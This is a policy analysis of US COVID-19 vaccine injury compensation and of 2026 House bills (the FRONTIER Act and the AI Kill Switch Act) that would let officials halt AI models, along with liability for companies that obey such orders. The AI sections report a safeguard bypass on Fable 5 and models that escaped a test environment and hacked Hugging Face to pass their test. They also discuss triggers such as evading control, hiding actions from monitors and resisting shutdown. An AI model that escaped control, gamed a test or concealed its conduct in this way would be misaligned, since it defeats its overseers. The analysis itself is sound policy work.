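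The 60 payments totaled $7,449,031, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (Rohde, 2026). Rohde, who has written two books on the VICP, counts three deaths among them, partly by matching payments to the fixed death benefit. The average payment was about $124,000, but a few large awards account for most of the money. HRSA (2025) lists 30 payments for COVID-19 vaccines made by April 2025, with a median of about $4,200. One person with a rare clotting disorder received $2.56 million and another claimant received $370,376, while the other 28 received less than $115,000 in total. Twenty-five of the 30 payments were for inflammation of the heart. Most of the payments were probably so small because other insurers have to pay first.

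HRSA has been deciding claims faster, but mainly by closing incomplete ones. Across all products, it made about 4,500 decisions between June 2024 and June 2026, slightly more than its target of 2,000 a year. About 57 percent were denials for missing medical records, while such denials made up only 14 percent of earlier decisions. Some claimants may have given up after years of waiting, and others may never have had records that supported their claim. At the same pace, HRSA would need about three more years to clear the backlog.

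### What the low approval rate means

The low approval rate of 1.5 percent does not show that HRSA wrongly denied the other claims. More than 260 million Americans received a COVID-19 vaccine, so many will have fallen ill after a dose by coincidence. Serious reactions are rare. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, follows about five in every million doses, for example.

HRSA (2026) lists 412 claims that it had rejected by November 1, 2026, because the CICP does not cover the product involved. Of these, 255 were for deaths blamed on poor nursing home care, and one was for a vehicle accident. These rejections weaken nursing homes' argument in court that the compensation fund had replaced negligence suits.

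The approval rate is higher among claims that HRSA decided on the medical evidence. It approved 109 of these 1,566 claims, or 7 percent, and denied the other 1,457 for lack of proof or a covered injury. The VICP's rate is about 50 percent. By the same date, it had found 13,109 of 26,410 decided petitions compensable and paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026). But VICP petitioners usually have lawyers, who can screen out weak cases, and can draw on decades of research on many of the vaccines. About 60 percent of VICP awards also come from settlements, which do not require a finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

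The stronger criticism is that three-quarters of the COVID-19 decisions were denials for missed deadlines or missing records. HRSA never had to decide whether a vaccine had injured any of those 5,577 people, so nobody knows how many had vaccine injuries. Without court review, outsiders also cannot easily check whether HRSA judged the medical evidence correctly in the remaining cases.

### Schemes in other countries

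GAO counted 38 foreign countries with programs that covered COVID-19 vaccine injuries, nine of them created during the pandemic. It studied four of these programs, along with an international scheme for people in 92 low- and middle-income countries who received vaccines through COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing program. All five gave claimants more time to file than the CICP did. Canada and Singapore allowed three years, the COVAX scheme up to five, Switzerland at least five and Sweden ten.

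Singapore and the COVAX scheme paid fixed sums based on the severity of the injury, which spares claimants from documenting every expense. Sweden's program, an insurer owned by drug companies, also pays for pain and suffering. It can collect medical records itself with a claimant's permission, which would help in the United States, where missing records are the most common reason for denial.

Sweden also had contracts for extra medical reviewers before the pandemic, and an official told GAO that the surge of claims did not lengthen its average decision time. HRSA signed a similar agreement in July 2022, but can use it only when it has money to pay the reviewers. GAO's study shows that a one-year deadline is unusually short. It does not establish that the foreign schemes compensated a larger share of people with genuine injuries, because GAO did not compare approval rates and the countries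 use different standards of proof.

### Challenges in court

Some claimants have argued in court that the CICP violates due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. HHS promotes vaccines and also decides whether they caused an injury, without a hearing or review by a judge. The government can argue that Congress did not have to create the program and may set its terms. That argument is weaker than it would be for an ordinary benefit, because Congress created the program for people after taking away their right to sue. Even if the claimants won completely, they would probably get a better hearing rather than larger payments, since the PREP Act limits what the program can pay.

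mctlaw has tried another approach, suing HHS for failing to add COVID-19 vaccines to the VICP's list. The health secretary must add a vaccine within two years after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, and the CDC did so for COVID-19 vaccines in February 2023. In May 2026 the VICP still excluded them, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted. The firm has a good argument that HHS missed the deadline, but winning would not be enough to open the VICP to claimants. A listing has no effect until Congress taxes the vaccine, and the CICP remains the exclusive remedy while the PREP Act declaration covers it.

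### A table of presumed injuries

HHS began developing a COVID-19 injury table in February 2022 and planned to propose one in November 2024. In July 2026 it was seeking to add COVID-19 vaccines and treatments to the program's tables, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A table would speed up decisions on well-established injuries such as heart inflammation. It could also help people who missed the filing deadline, because those who newly qualify under a table have a year from its publication to file.

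A table could list injuries that the evidence does not support. The PREP Act requires the same compelling evidence for listing an injury as for an individual claim, but the secretary judges whether that evidence exists, and Secretary Kennedy is a longtime critic of vaccines. In October 2026 HHS announced a plan for research on vaccine injuries that includes paying doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). More reports could reveal a rare injury sooner, but they will also include more coincidental illnesses, so a rise in reports would be a poor reason to add an injury to the table.

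Paying some people whose illness had another cause might be acceptable if it made decisions quicker. The greater harm would be misleading the public, since many people would take a listing in the table as an official finding that the vaccine causes the disease. Keeping the table close to the National Academies' review would largely avoid this problem.

### The Doggett–Smucker bill

On July 14, 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to open the VICP to people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026) criticizes the CICP for "nominal payouts" and says that prompt, fair compensation would increase confidence in vaccines. The law firm mctlaw and React-19, a group for people who say the vaccines injured them, helped draft the bill. AVAC (2026),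 a coalition that promotes adult vaccination, also supports it. mctlaw has a financial interest, because the VICP pays lawyers and the CICP does not, but support from both patients and vaccine advocates is unusual in this debate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would give HHS 60 days to issue rules adding COVID-19 vaccines to the VICP's table. It would raise both the death payment and the cap on pain and suffering to $600,000. It would also extend the deadline for injury claims to five years, require at least ten special masters and increase the tax to $2.20 a dose.

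Smucker's office says the bill would transfer pending claims, but the text makes people eligible to file a new petition. This could help more people than a transfer would, because many who missed the CICP's deadline could try again. Under existing VICP rules, when a change to the table makes someone newly eligible, that person has two years to file over an injury from the eight years before the change. The earliest injuries from the vaccination campaign, in late 2020, would start to fall outside the eight-year limit in late 2028.

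The bill would leave PREP Act immunity in place. VICP petitioners can normally reject an award and sue the manufacturer, within limits, but people injured by COVID-19 vaccines would still have to meet the PREP Act's conditions for a lawsuit. Because the bill covers only vaccines, the COVID-19 claims that concern other products, as many as 3,097, would stay in the CICP.

The VICP might struggle with the extra work. If most people with pending vaccine claims filed petitions, its caseload would probably more than double, and two more special masters would not be enough. Under the bill, HHS would estimate the cost of clearing both programs' backlogs, but the bill does not provide the money.

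Congress Docket's *To repeal sections 319F-3 and 319F-4 of the Public Health Service Act* describes a rival bill that would abolish both the immunity and the CICP. Restoring the right to sue would most help people harmed by a careless manufacturer or provider. But a lawsuit generally requires proof of causation and of either fault or a defective product. Someone with a rare side effect that the manufacturer had properly warned about would probably lose in court, and would no longer have a compensation program to turn to.

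## The 2026 bills to halt dangerous AI models, compared with the pandemic statutes

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two new AI models, and in July other models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Congress had passed no law designed for such events. On July 23, members of the House introduced two bills that would authorize halt orders, which are government orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of an AI model. Both bills would create a standby power, as the health statutes do, but the two bills differ greatly in what an official must find before issuing an order and in how an order ends.

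### The Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face breach

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a general-use model from the AI company Anthropic. Users who bypassed the safeguards could get the model to find software security flaws and show how to exploit them. After the government learned of this, Commerce placed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, and Commerce lifted the controls later that month, so the shutdown lasted about three weeks at most.

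Export law let the department act quickly, but it sorted users by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. An American criminal could have misused the model as easily as a foreign one. The Title 42 border expulsions had a similar flaw because they sorted travelers mainly by legal status rather than infection.

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on its models, one of them unreleased, and that the company had been testing their ability to carry out complex cyberattacks. The models left a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. They combined several security flaws, including one that was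 previously unknown.

### Halt orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the broader of the two bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce halt a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" if it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the secretary could not use this power to halt a dangerous model trained with less computing.

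The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
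- a model evading the control of its developer or user

"Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending. This trigger is far more specific than the one in Section 319. But the figures describe only how bad the harm might be and set no minimum probability. Two secretaries could look at the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack was "material".

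Every halt would begin with a provisional order, which the secretary could issue after only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. It can cover all uses of a model or only some, and it normally extends to modified versions and to later models that the developer trains largely on the halted model's outputs.

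Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has until day 10 to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, so by day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the ruling if that comes sooner. To keep the model offline, the secretary must issue a final order by then. A final order issued on day 45 would last until day 135. If the developer instead requested a hearing on day 1, the ruling would come by day 31, the provisional order would lapse by day 38, and a final order would expire by day 128.

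The secretary cannot gain time by delaying the hearing, because once a developer has requested one, the secretary must rule on it before issuing a final order, and the provisional order still lapses on day 45. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the secretary conducts the hearing, so the department is reviewing its own order.

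At this stage, courts could hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, but they could not review the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a decision. In the cruise case, Florida waited 71 days for a preliminary ruling. At that pace, a developer that filed on day 45 would get a ruling on day 116, with 19 days of the final order left.

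The secretary must send Congress a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days, but Congress does not vote on the orders. Final orders must also be public, apart from redactions, while provisional ones need not be. A company that ignored a provisional order for 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation, and anyone who willfully defied the order could face up to ten years in prison.

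### Halt orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shorter bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill would initially cover a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

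DHS could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include unintended model conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and a model's concealment of what it is doing from a monitoring system. They would also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

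This trigger applies only after something has gone wrong, but it can be easy to meet because most of the listed incidents require no injury or damage. Read literally, the loss-of-control provision might cover a coding assistant that deleted a failing software test when its user wanted the software fixed. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that DHS's response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". For example, DHS could suspend particular accounts instead of shutting the model down.

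A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and its silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order at any time in the first 60 days.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect |
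| 2 | | Last day to ask DHS to reconsider |
| 3 | Last day to notify Congress | |
| 7 | | Last day for DHS to answer a request made on day 2 |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 40 | Last day to rule on a request made on day 10 | |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses or a final order replaces it | |
| 60 | | Last day to go to court |
| 135 | Final order issued on day 45 lapses unless renewed | Order still in force |

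The Kill Switch Act gives companies faster access to a judge, but its orders never expire. DHS does not have to lift an order when the danger has passed, or state what would end it. A company that repaired its model on day 90 would have missed both deadlines for challenging the order, so the order would end only if DHS chose to lift it.

### Whether the bills fit the 2026 incidents

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The office presented the Kill Switch Act as an answer to both that episode and the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's text fits neither well.

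The Fable 5 shutdown followed researchers' discovery of a bypass that got the model to do what they asked. Unless someone had already used it to cause serious harm, there was probably no covered incident, so DHS could not have issued an order.

The Hugging Face breach might not count as a covered incident, because such incidents must happen outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. DHS could make a good case that it does count, because the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and the models had left theirs. OpenAI's unreleased model is harder to cover, because the bill is aimed at systems that companies make available to others.

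The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better because it covers development and internal use. A model had escaped its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, and the bill lists both. The secretary would still have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Fable 5 case would have depended on the same finding. If the secretary had made that finding, Commerce could have restricted the dangerous use for everyone, without sorting users by nationality.

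### Triggers, clocks and exits

| | Section 319 | Cruise No Sail Order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public health emergency, undefined | Possible infection aboard and inadequate state measures | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | Health secretary | CDC director | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
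| Time limit | 90 days | Chosen by the CDC | Up to 45 days, then 90 | None |
| Basis for renewal | The same facts are enough | CDC's judgment | A new finding on current facts | No renewal needed |
| Duty to lift | None | None in the statute | When the risk ends or the stated criteria are met | None |
| Notice to Congress | 48 hours | None in the statute | 3 days | A report, with no deadline |

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision covers renewals, which were the weakest part of Section 319. Health secretaries renewed the COVID-19 emergency 13 times with notices that gave almost no reasons. Like Section 319, the FRONTIER Act allows unlimited renewals, but each needs a written statement of facts showing that the risk is still imminent, and a court can review it. Secretary Becerra's last renewal, which he justified partly by the need for an orderly transition, would probably fail that test.

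The bill also blocks the kind of repeat declaration that Wisconsin's governor used to avoid a time limit. The commerce secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

Requiring stated exit criteria would have helped the cruise lines, which waited five months for the CDC's instructions on port agreements. But the bill does not require the criteria to be measurable. An order could last until the developer has "adequately reduced" the risk, and the developer would not know how much reduction was enough.

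The FRONTIER Act is meant to keep officials from combining powers under several statutes, as they did for COVID-19. Federal officials, including the president, could use only Section 8 to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, officials could switch to a law with no time limit, as Michigan's governor did.

If Congress passed both AI bills as written, DHS's open-ended power could become a similar way around the limits on Commerce. However, the FRONTIER Act bars other routes unless a law "expressly refers" to Section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not mention it. A company could therefore argue that a DHS order was unenforceable. DHS could answer that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk, or that Congress would not have passed a second law with no effect. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating how the two powers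 fit together.

The exclusivity clause also offers some protection against repurposing, which was the main problem with Title 42, but that protection depends on the government's reason for acting. Commerce could again use export controls if it described its concern as foreign access to a sensitive technology. The developer could sue, but would have to show that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Evidence of that may take years to emerge, since the best evidence about who had wanted the Title 42 order came from testimony two years later.

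Officials could also misuse Section 8 by threatening a company with a 45-day halt to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. The threat would be powerful, especially just before a product launch, because no judge could review whether the evidence justified the halt. The duty to notify Congress would make this riskier for the secretary but would not prevent it.

The clause binds only federal officials. The bill's separate limits on state law cover disclosure, audits and incident reports, so they do not clearly prevent a state from creating its own power to halt AI models. A state where a large AI company is based might want the kind of authority that governors used in 2020.

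### The cruise order as the closest precedent

Most of the COVID-19 declarations relaxed rules, released money or protected people from lawsuits, and hospitals and states wanted them to continue. A halt order forbids a company to do something, so the No Sail Order is a better guide to how one might work. It stopped a few large companies from operating, took effect without a hearing and provided no compensation. Neither AI bill would compensate a developer or its customers for a halt.

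The cruise litigation suggests that the wording of a halt power matters as much as its deadlines. Florida won its injunction largely because Section 361 did not clearly authorize the CDC to close an industry. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by expressly allowing the secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Kill Switch Act lets DHS order proportionate action that "may include" listed steps, such as shutting a model down. This clearly authorizes a shutdown, but a company could argue, as Florida did, that DHS cannot order action very different from the listed steps.

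Enforcement would be harder than it was with cruise ships. The Coast Guard could see whether a ship had left port with passengers. Outsiders could tell whether a company had taken a public chatbot offline, but not whether its own staff were still using the model. The Kill Switch Act would have DHS check compliance through audits, data from the company's systems or on-site inspection. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides for penalties and court orders but not inspections, even though this is the only bill whose orders can clearly reach models that a company uses internally.

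### Where the comparison may mislead

AI incidents may unfold much faster than epidemics. Kory Daniels of the security company LevelBlue told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to respond "at machine speed", and pointed to Microsoft's advice to install security updates within three days instead of two to four weeks. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident to DHS, which looks slow by comparison. The need for speed also supports letting officials act before a hearing, as both bills do. But a power that must start quickly can still end on a fixed day, so speed is not a good argument against expiry dates.

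An epidemic usually subsides, but a model is as capable on day 135 as on day 0. The danger falls only if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or if others strengthen their defenses. Renewals would therefore serve more to check repairs than to wait for better conditions, which favors specific exit criteria.

A halt order would also face the opposite political pressure from the public health emergency, which became hard to end because millions of people's Medicaid coverage depended on it. The company, its investors and its customers would all want the AI emergency to end, and only competitors would gain from keeping it. The greater danger may be that officials lift an order too soon or never issue one, particularly if hospitals or power companies rely on the model. The Kill Switch Act accounts for this reliance by directing DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure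 and the use of backup systems when it writes its rules.

Secrecy makes outside criticism harder. Epidemiologists could dispute the Title 42 order because they had public data on where the virus was spreading. Evidence that a model can help build a weapon would come mostly from the developer or from classified tests, and publishing it might help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions and classified annexes for this reason. Judges and congressional committees would therefore have to do more of the checking that scientists and journalists did during the pandemic, which makes the 45 days without court review of the evidence more difficult to justify.

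Because few companies develop these models, a halt order is easier to deliver than a stay-at-home order, and easier to abuse. A stay-at-home order applied to nearly everyone in a state, so a governor who issued a foolish one faced millions of angry voters. A halt order names one developer, whose rivals could take its customers while its model was offline. Unlike most people who lost work in 2020, the developer would have the money and lawyers to defend itself, but these would be of limited use until a court could consider the evidence.

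Foreign competition is a stronger objection. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law in principle but warned that criminals could use "open or foreign copies no US order can reach". Halting one company's model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available abroad. The FRONTIER Act handles this awkwardly, because the release of a comparable foreign model might not end an order. The Act excludes risks from information that is already public, but this exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model. A halt would still be useful, even if similar models exist elsewhere, when the danger comes from a particular model acting outside its developer's control.

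Marlin's other criticisms apply to any shutdown system. Officials cannot stop a model whose misbehavior nobody has noticed, and shutting down an agent does not remove the access it has already gained to someone else's network. Criminals might also fake a shutdown order or hold the mechanism for ransom. Marlin also complained that nobody had defined who decides or how fast. The Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker and sets deadlines for appeals, but it gives DHS no deadline for issuing an order.

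### A British proposal and the status of the US bills

In May 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed a cybersecurity bill amendment that would let the government turn off data centers as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Several other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI also supported it. Orders under the US bills would go mainly to AI companies. A power over data centers could work even if a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its model, but it could also cut off unrelated customers whose data and software were in the same building.

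Neither US bill had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, which will give him a say in the agenda when his party takes control of the House. His office cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is encouraging for the part of his bill that requires the capability, but it does not show that voters want DHS to decide when companies must use it.

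The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Much of the disagreement over it concerns state law rather than the emergency power. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but the sponsors had not released its text by the end of the month. Any bill that does not pass before the session ends must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

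## Liability protection for companies that obey an AI halt order

A company that obeys a halt order has to cut off people who have paid for its model and may depend on it. Customers could sue for breach of contract, people injured when a service fails could sue for negligence, and shareholders could sue over their losses. The cloud provider that hosts the model could face similar suits. Neither of the bills introduced in July 2026 would protect companies from these claims, though one would give broad immunity to the auditors who inspect AI developers. Existing law defeats many of the claims, but it protects a company less reliably when the company's own carelessness helped cause the order.

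### A hospital loses its warning system

Suppose a hospital system pays a software company $12 million a year for a service that scans patient records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The service runs on a frontier model that the software company rents from a large developer through a cloud provider. At 2 a.m. the commerce secretary serves the developer a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and the model goes offline within the hour. That night, staff miss one patient's infection for several hours, and she loses a leg. Over the next 45 days, the hospitals spend $4 million on extra nurses. The developer's share price falls a fifth.

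The hospitals' contract claim depends first on the force majeure clause, which excuses a company when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. These clauses may list earthquakes and wars but not regulatory action. Terms.Law, which broadcasts commentary by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov, pointed this out after the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026.

Courts filled similar gaps during COVID-19. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York released the auction house Phillips from a contract to sell a painting. The contract excused nonperformance caused by events beyond the parties' reasonable control, and the court held that this covered the pandemic and the state's closure orders, although the clause named neither. But courts may excuse only the obligations that an order prevents a company from meeting. When Illinois banned indoor dining in 2020, a bankruptcy judge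 in Chicago ruled that a restaurant still owed about a quarter of its rent, because it could have sold takeout. An AI developer ordered to halt only some uses would probably have to keep providing the others.

A company without a suitable clause could argue that the order made performance impracticable. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. For services, judges usually apply similar principles from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of case law.

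The Restatement's defense protects only a company that was not at fault. A halt order must describe the practices that created the danger, so a customer could cite the order to argue that the developer was at fault. The defense also fails if the company could have performed some other way. If the software company promised sepsis alerts rather than access to a particular model, it would have to switch to any suitable model available. Terms.Law warns that an intermediary may owe its customers more than its suppliers owe it.

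Even if the defense succeeds, the hospitals should not have to pay for a service they did not receive. Unless the contract provides otherwise, they could recover about $1.5 million of their annual fee for the 45 days. They would probably have to cover the $4 million in extra staffing costs themselves, because software contracts commonly exclude such losses or cap damages.

The injured patient has no contract with the developer, so she would have to sue for negligence. Preemption would probably defeat a claim that the developer should have kept the model running, because a company cannot obey both a federal order to stop and a state-law duty to continue. Preemption would be less help against a claim that the developer carelessly failed to warn hospitals before cutting them off, when it could have done so. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers,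 which would include ordinary negligence law. The patient may have a better case against the hospital if it had no backup procedure.

Shareholders could not easily sue the directors for obeying a halt order, because directors have no right to break the law to protect profits. Shareholders would have a better claim if the company had misled them about the model's safety.

### Immunity for auditors but not for companies that obey

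Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI developers would have to hire a government-licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. Section 5(q) of the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would give these auditors immunity from "all claims for loss" resulting from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The wording closely follows the PREP Act. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the bill defines by citing the PREP Act.

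The standard of proof and the limits on demanding documents also match the PREP Act's, but people could sue in any appropriate federal district court, not just the one in Washington. Auditors who followed the bill and Commerce's guidance would have a complete defense. The bill creates no compensation fund. A business whose property a model destroyed could not recover from the auditor, even for willful misconduct, but could still sue the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the auditors' duties in some detail but does not mention their immunity.

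Auditors may need some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a firm that had earned only a modest fee. But Section 5(q) protects them unevenly. It covers losses from a catastrophe, so an auditor that carelessly misses a danger is immune. If an auditor raises a false alarm and Commerce halts a harmless model, the developer could argue that the immunity does not apply because no catastrophe occurred. The auditor could answer that the bill required it to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and its contract might also limit its liability. Even so, an auditor unsure whether to report would have more immunity if it said nothing. The threat of losing its license for approving unsafe models only partly offsets this incentive.

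Section 8, which authorizes halt orders, provides no immunity for obeying one. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the halted activity. A cloud provider that knowingly kept hosting the model could therefore face the same penalty as the developer, up to $10 million a day. But only the developer can request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted, so the cloud provider would have little say in whether the order continued.

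Section 8's limits on court review would help companies sued by their customers. A hospital that sued its AI provider in state court probably could not argue that the order was unjustified and the provider should have ignored it, because only the federal courts in Washington could decide whether the order was justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides no immunity either. The House text sets fines of up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions and requires a company under an order to notify users as far as practicable. The company must also preserve the model and records of its operation. Those records could help people suing the company, because the bill exempts information given to DHS from public-records laws but does not clearly protect it from disclosure in a lawsuit.

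### Statutes that protect obedience

Several other statutes protect companies that follow government orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze assets and block transactions during a declared national emergency. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), a person who complies with an order is released from any obligation the order prevents them from meeting, and nobody is liable for actions taken in good-faith reliance on the Act. A bank that freezes a customer's account under sanctions can use this defense if the customer sues. The customer normally keeps a claim to the frozen money, but a hospital that loses an AI service because of a halt order cannot get back the days it went without it.

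Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects anyone from damages or penalties for acts resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under that law, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection can cover very large claims. In the 1960s, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the government wanted military production for the Vietnam War to come first. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976 and held that Section 707 could protect the manufacturer even when officials had made informal requests instead of issuing formal orders.

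Section 707 does not make the government pay if the defense fails. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that the section provided only immunity, and it refused to make the government reimburse two makers of the herbicide Agent Orange for settling veterans' lawsuits.

The third model comes from surveillance law. After the September 11 attacks, telephone companies helped the government conduct surveillance without the usual court orders, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted under a qualifying order or written assurance, or had not provided the alleged help. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

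The 2008 law also let companies move these suits from state to federal court, which avoided the kind of dispute that delayed the nursing home cases for years. AI companies would probably face the same dispute without a similar clause.

The surveillance law also shows a danger of protecting companies that obey the government. Suing the companies was one of the few ways to test whether the surveillance was legal, and immunity largely blocked those suits. The danger is smaller with a halt order, because the developer loses money and so has its own reason to challenge the government. It is greater if immunity also covers informal requests to restrict a model, because officials could then avoid the written findings, deadlines and notice to Congress that a formal order requires.

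### Harm from the shutdown and harm from the model

Immunity for obeying an order covers losses that occur because the model is off. Immunity for harm caused by the model is a separate question, but a careless drafter could easily combine the two. Suppose the model in the hospital example had helped criminals shut down a water system the day before the order. Obeying the order is no reason to shield the developer from the town's lawsuit over the attack, but a clause barring all claims "relating to" a halted model might do so. The PREP Act's broad wording led an appeals court to apply the Act's immunity to a written promise to pay for a volunteer's injuries.

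Some proposals protect developers from claims over what their models do. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), sponsored by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from liability for errors in AI products that professionals such as doctors use to serve clients. Developers would have to publish information about how the product works and its known limitations, and would remain liable for recklessness and willful misconduct. The bill covers errors in a product's output, so it would not clearly protect a developer that had switched the product off.

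A liability shield for obeying orders could also encourage delay. Suppose a developer discovers on Friday that its model is dangerous. If it shuts the model down at once, customers may sue, and it cannot say that the government made it act. If it waits until Commerce issues an order on Monday, it is immune. The FRONTIER Act makes this problem likely because it usually provides a notice period before an order. A developer that restricted its model during this period would be doing what the government wanted but would have no order to protect it from lawsuits.

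### Whether companies need a shield

In the hospital example, immunity would change fewer outcomes than the arguments for it suggest. Supporters can argue that lawyers should not have to study thousands of contracts while a dangerous model is running. It also seems unfair to make a company pay damages for doing what the law required.

| Claim | Likely result under existing law | Effect of immunity for obeying |
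|---|---|---|
| Hospitals sue the software company for $4 million | Probably fails, unless another model was available | Ends the case sooner, and may excuse a failure to switch models |
| Software company sues the developer | Depends on the contract and the developer's fault | Could protect a developer whose carelessness led to the order |
| Patient sues because the model was off | Probably fails | Ends the case sooner |
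| Patient sues because nobody warned the hospital | Could succeed | Depends on whether immunity covers a careless shutdown |
| Shareholders sue over hidden safety problems | Could succeed | None, if the immunity covers only obedience |

The bills' penalties also make a developer unlikely to defy a formal order. Customers' losses could exceed the fines. If a thousand customers lost $4 million each, their potential claims would total $4 billion, compared with $450 million in fines for a single 45-day violation. But damages caps and existing defenses would reduce those claims, and executives could go to prison under the FRONTIER Act for willfully defying an order.

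The case for protection is stronger when an order's limits are unclear. When Anthropic cut off all Fable 5 users, an American customer could have argued that the government had ordered the company to block only foreign nationals. Anthropic could have answered that it had no other practical way to obey. A company worried about losing that argument might interpret the next order too narrowly and leave dangerous access open. Cloud providers face a similar problem because they may know little about the order or the danger.

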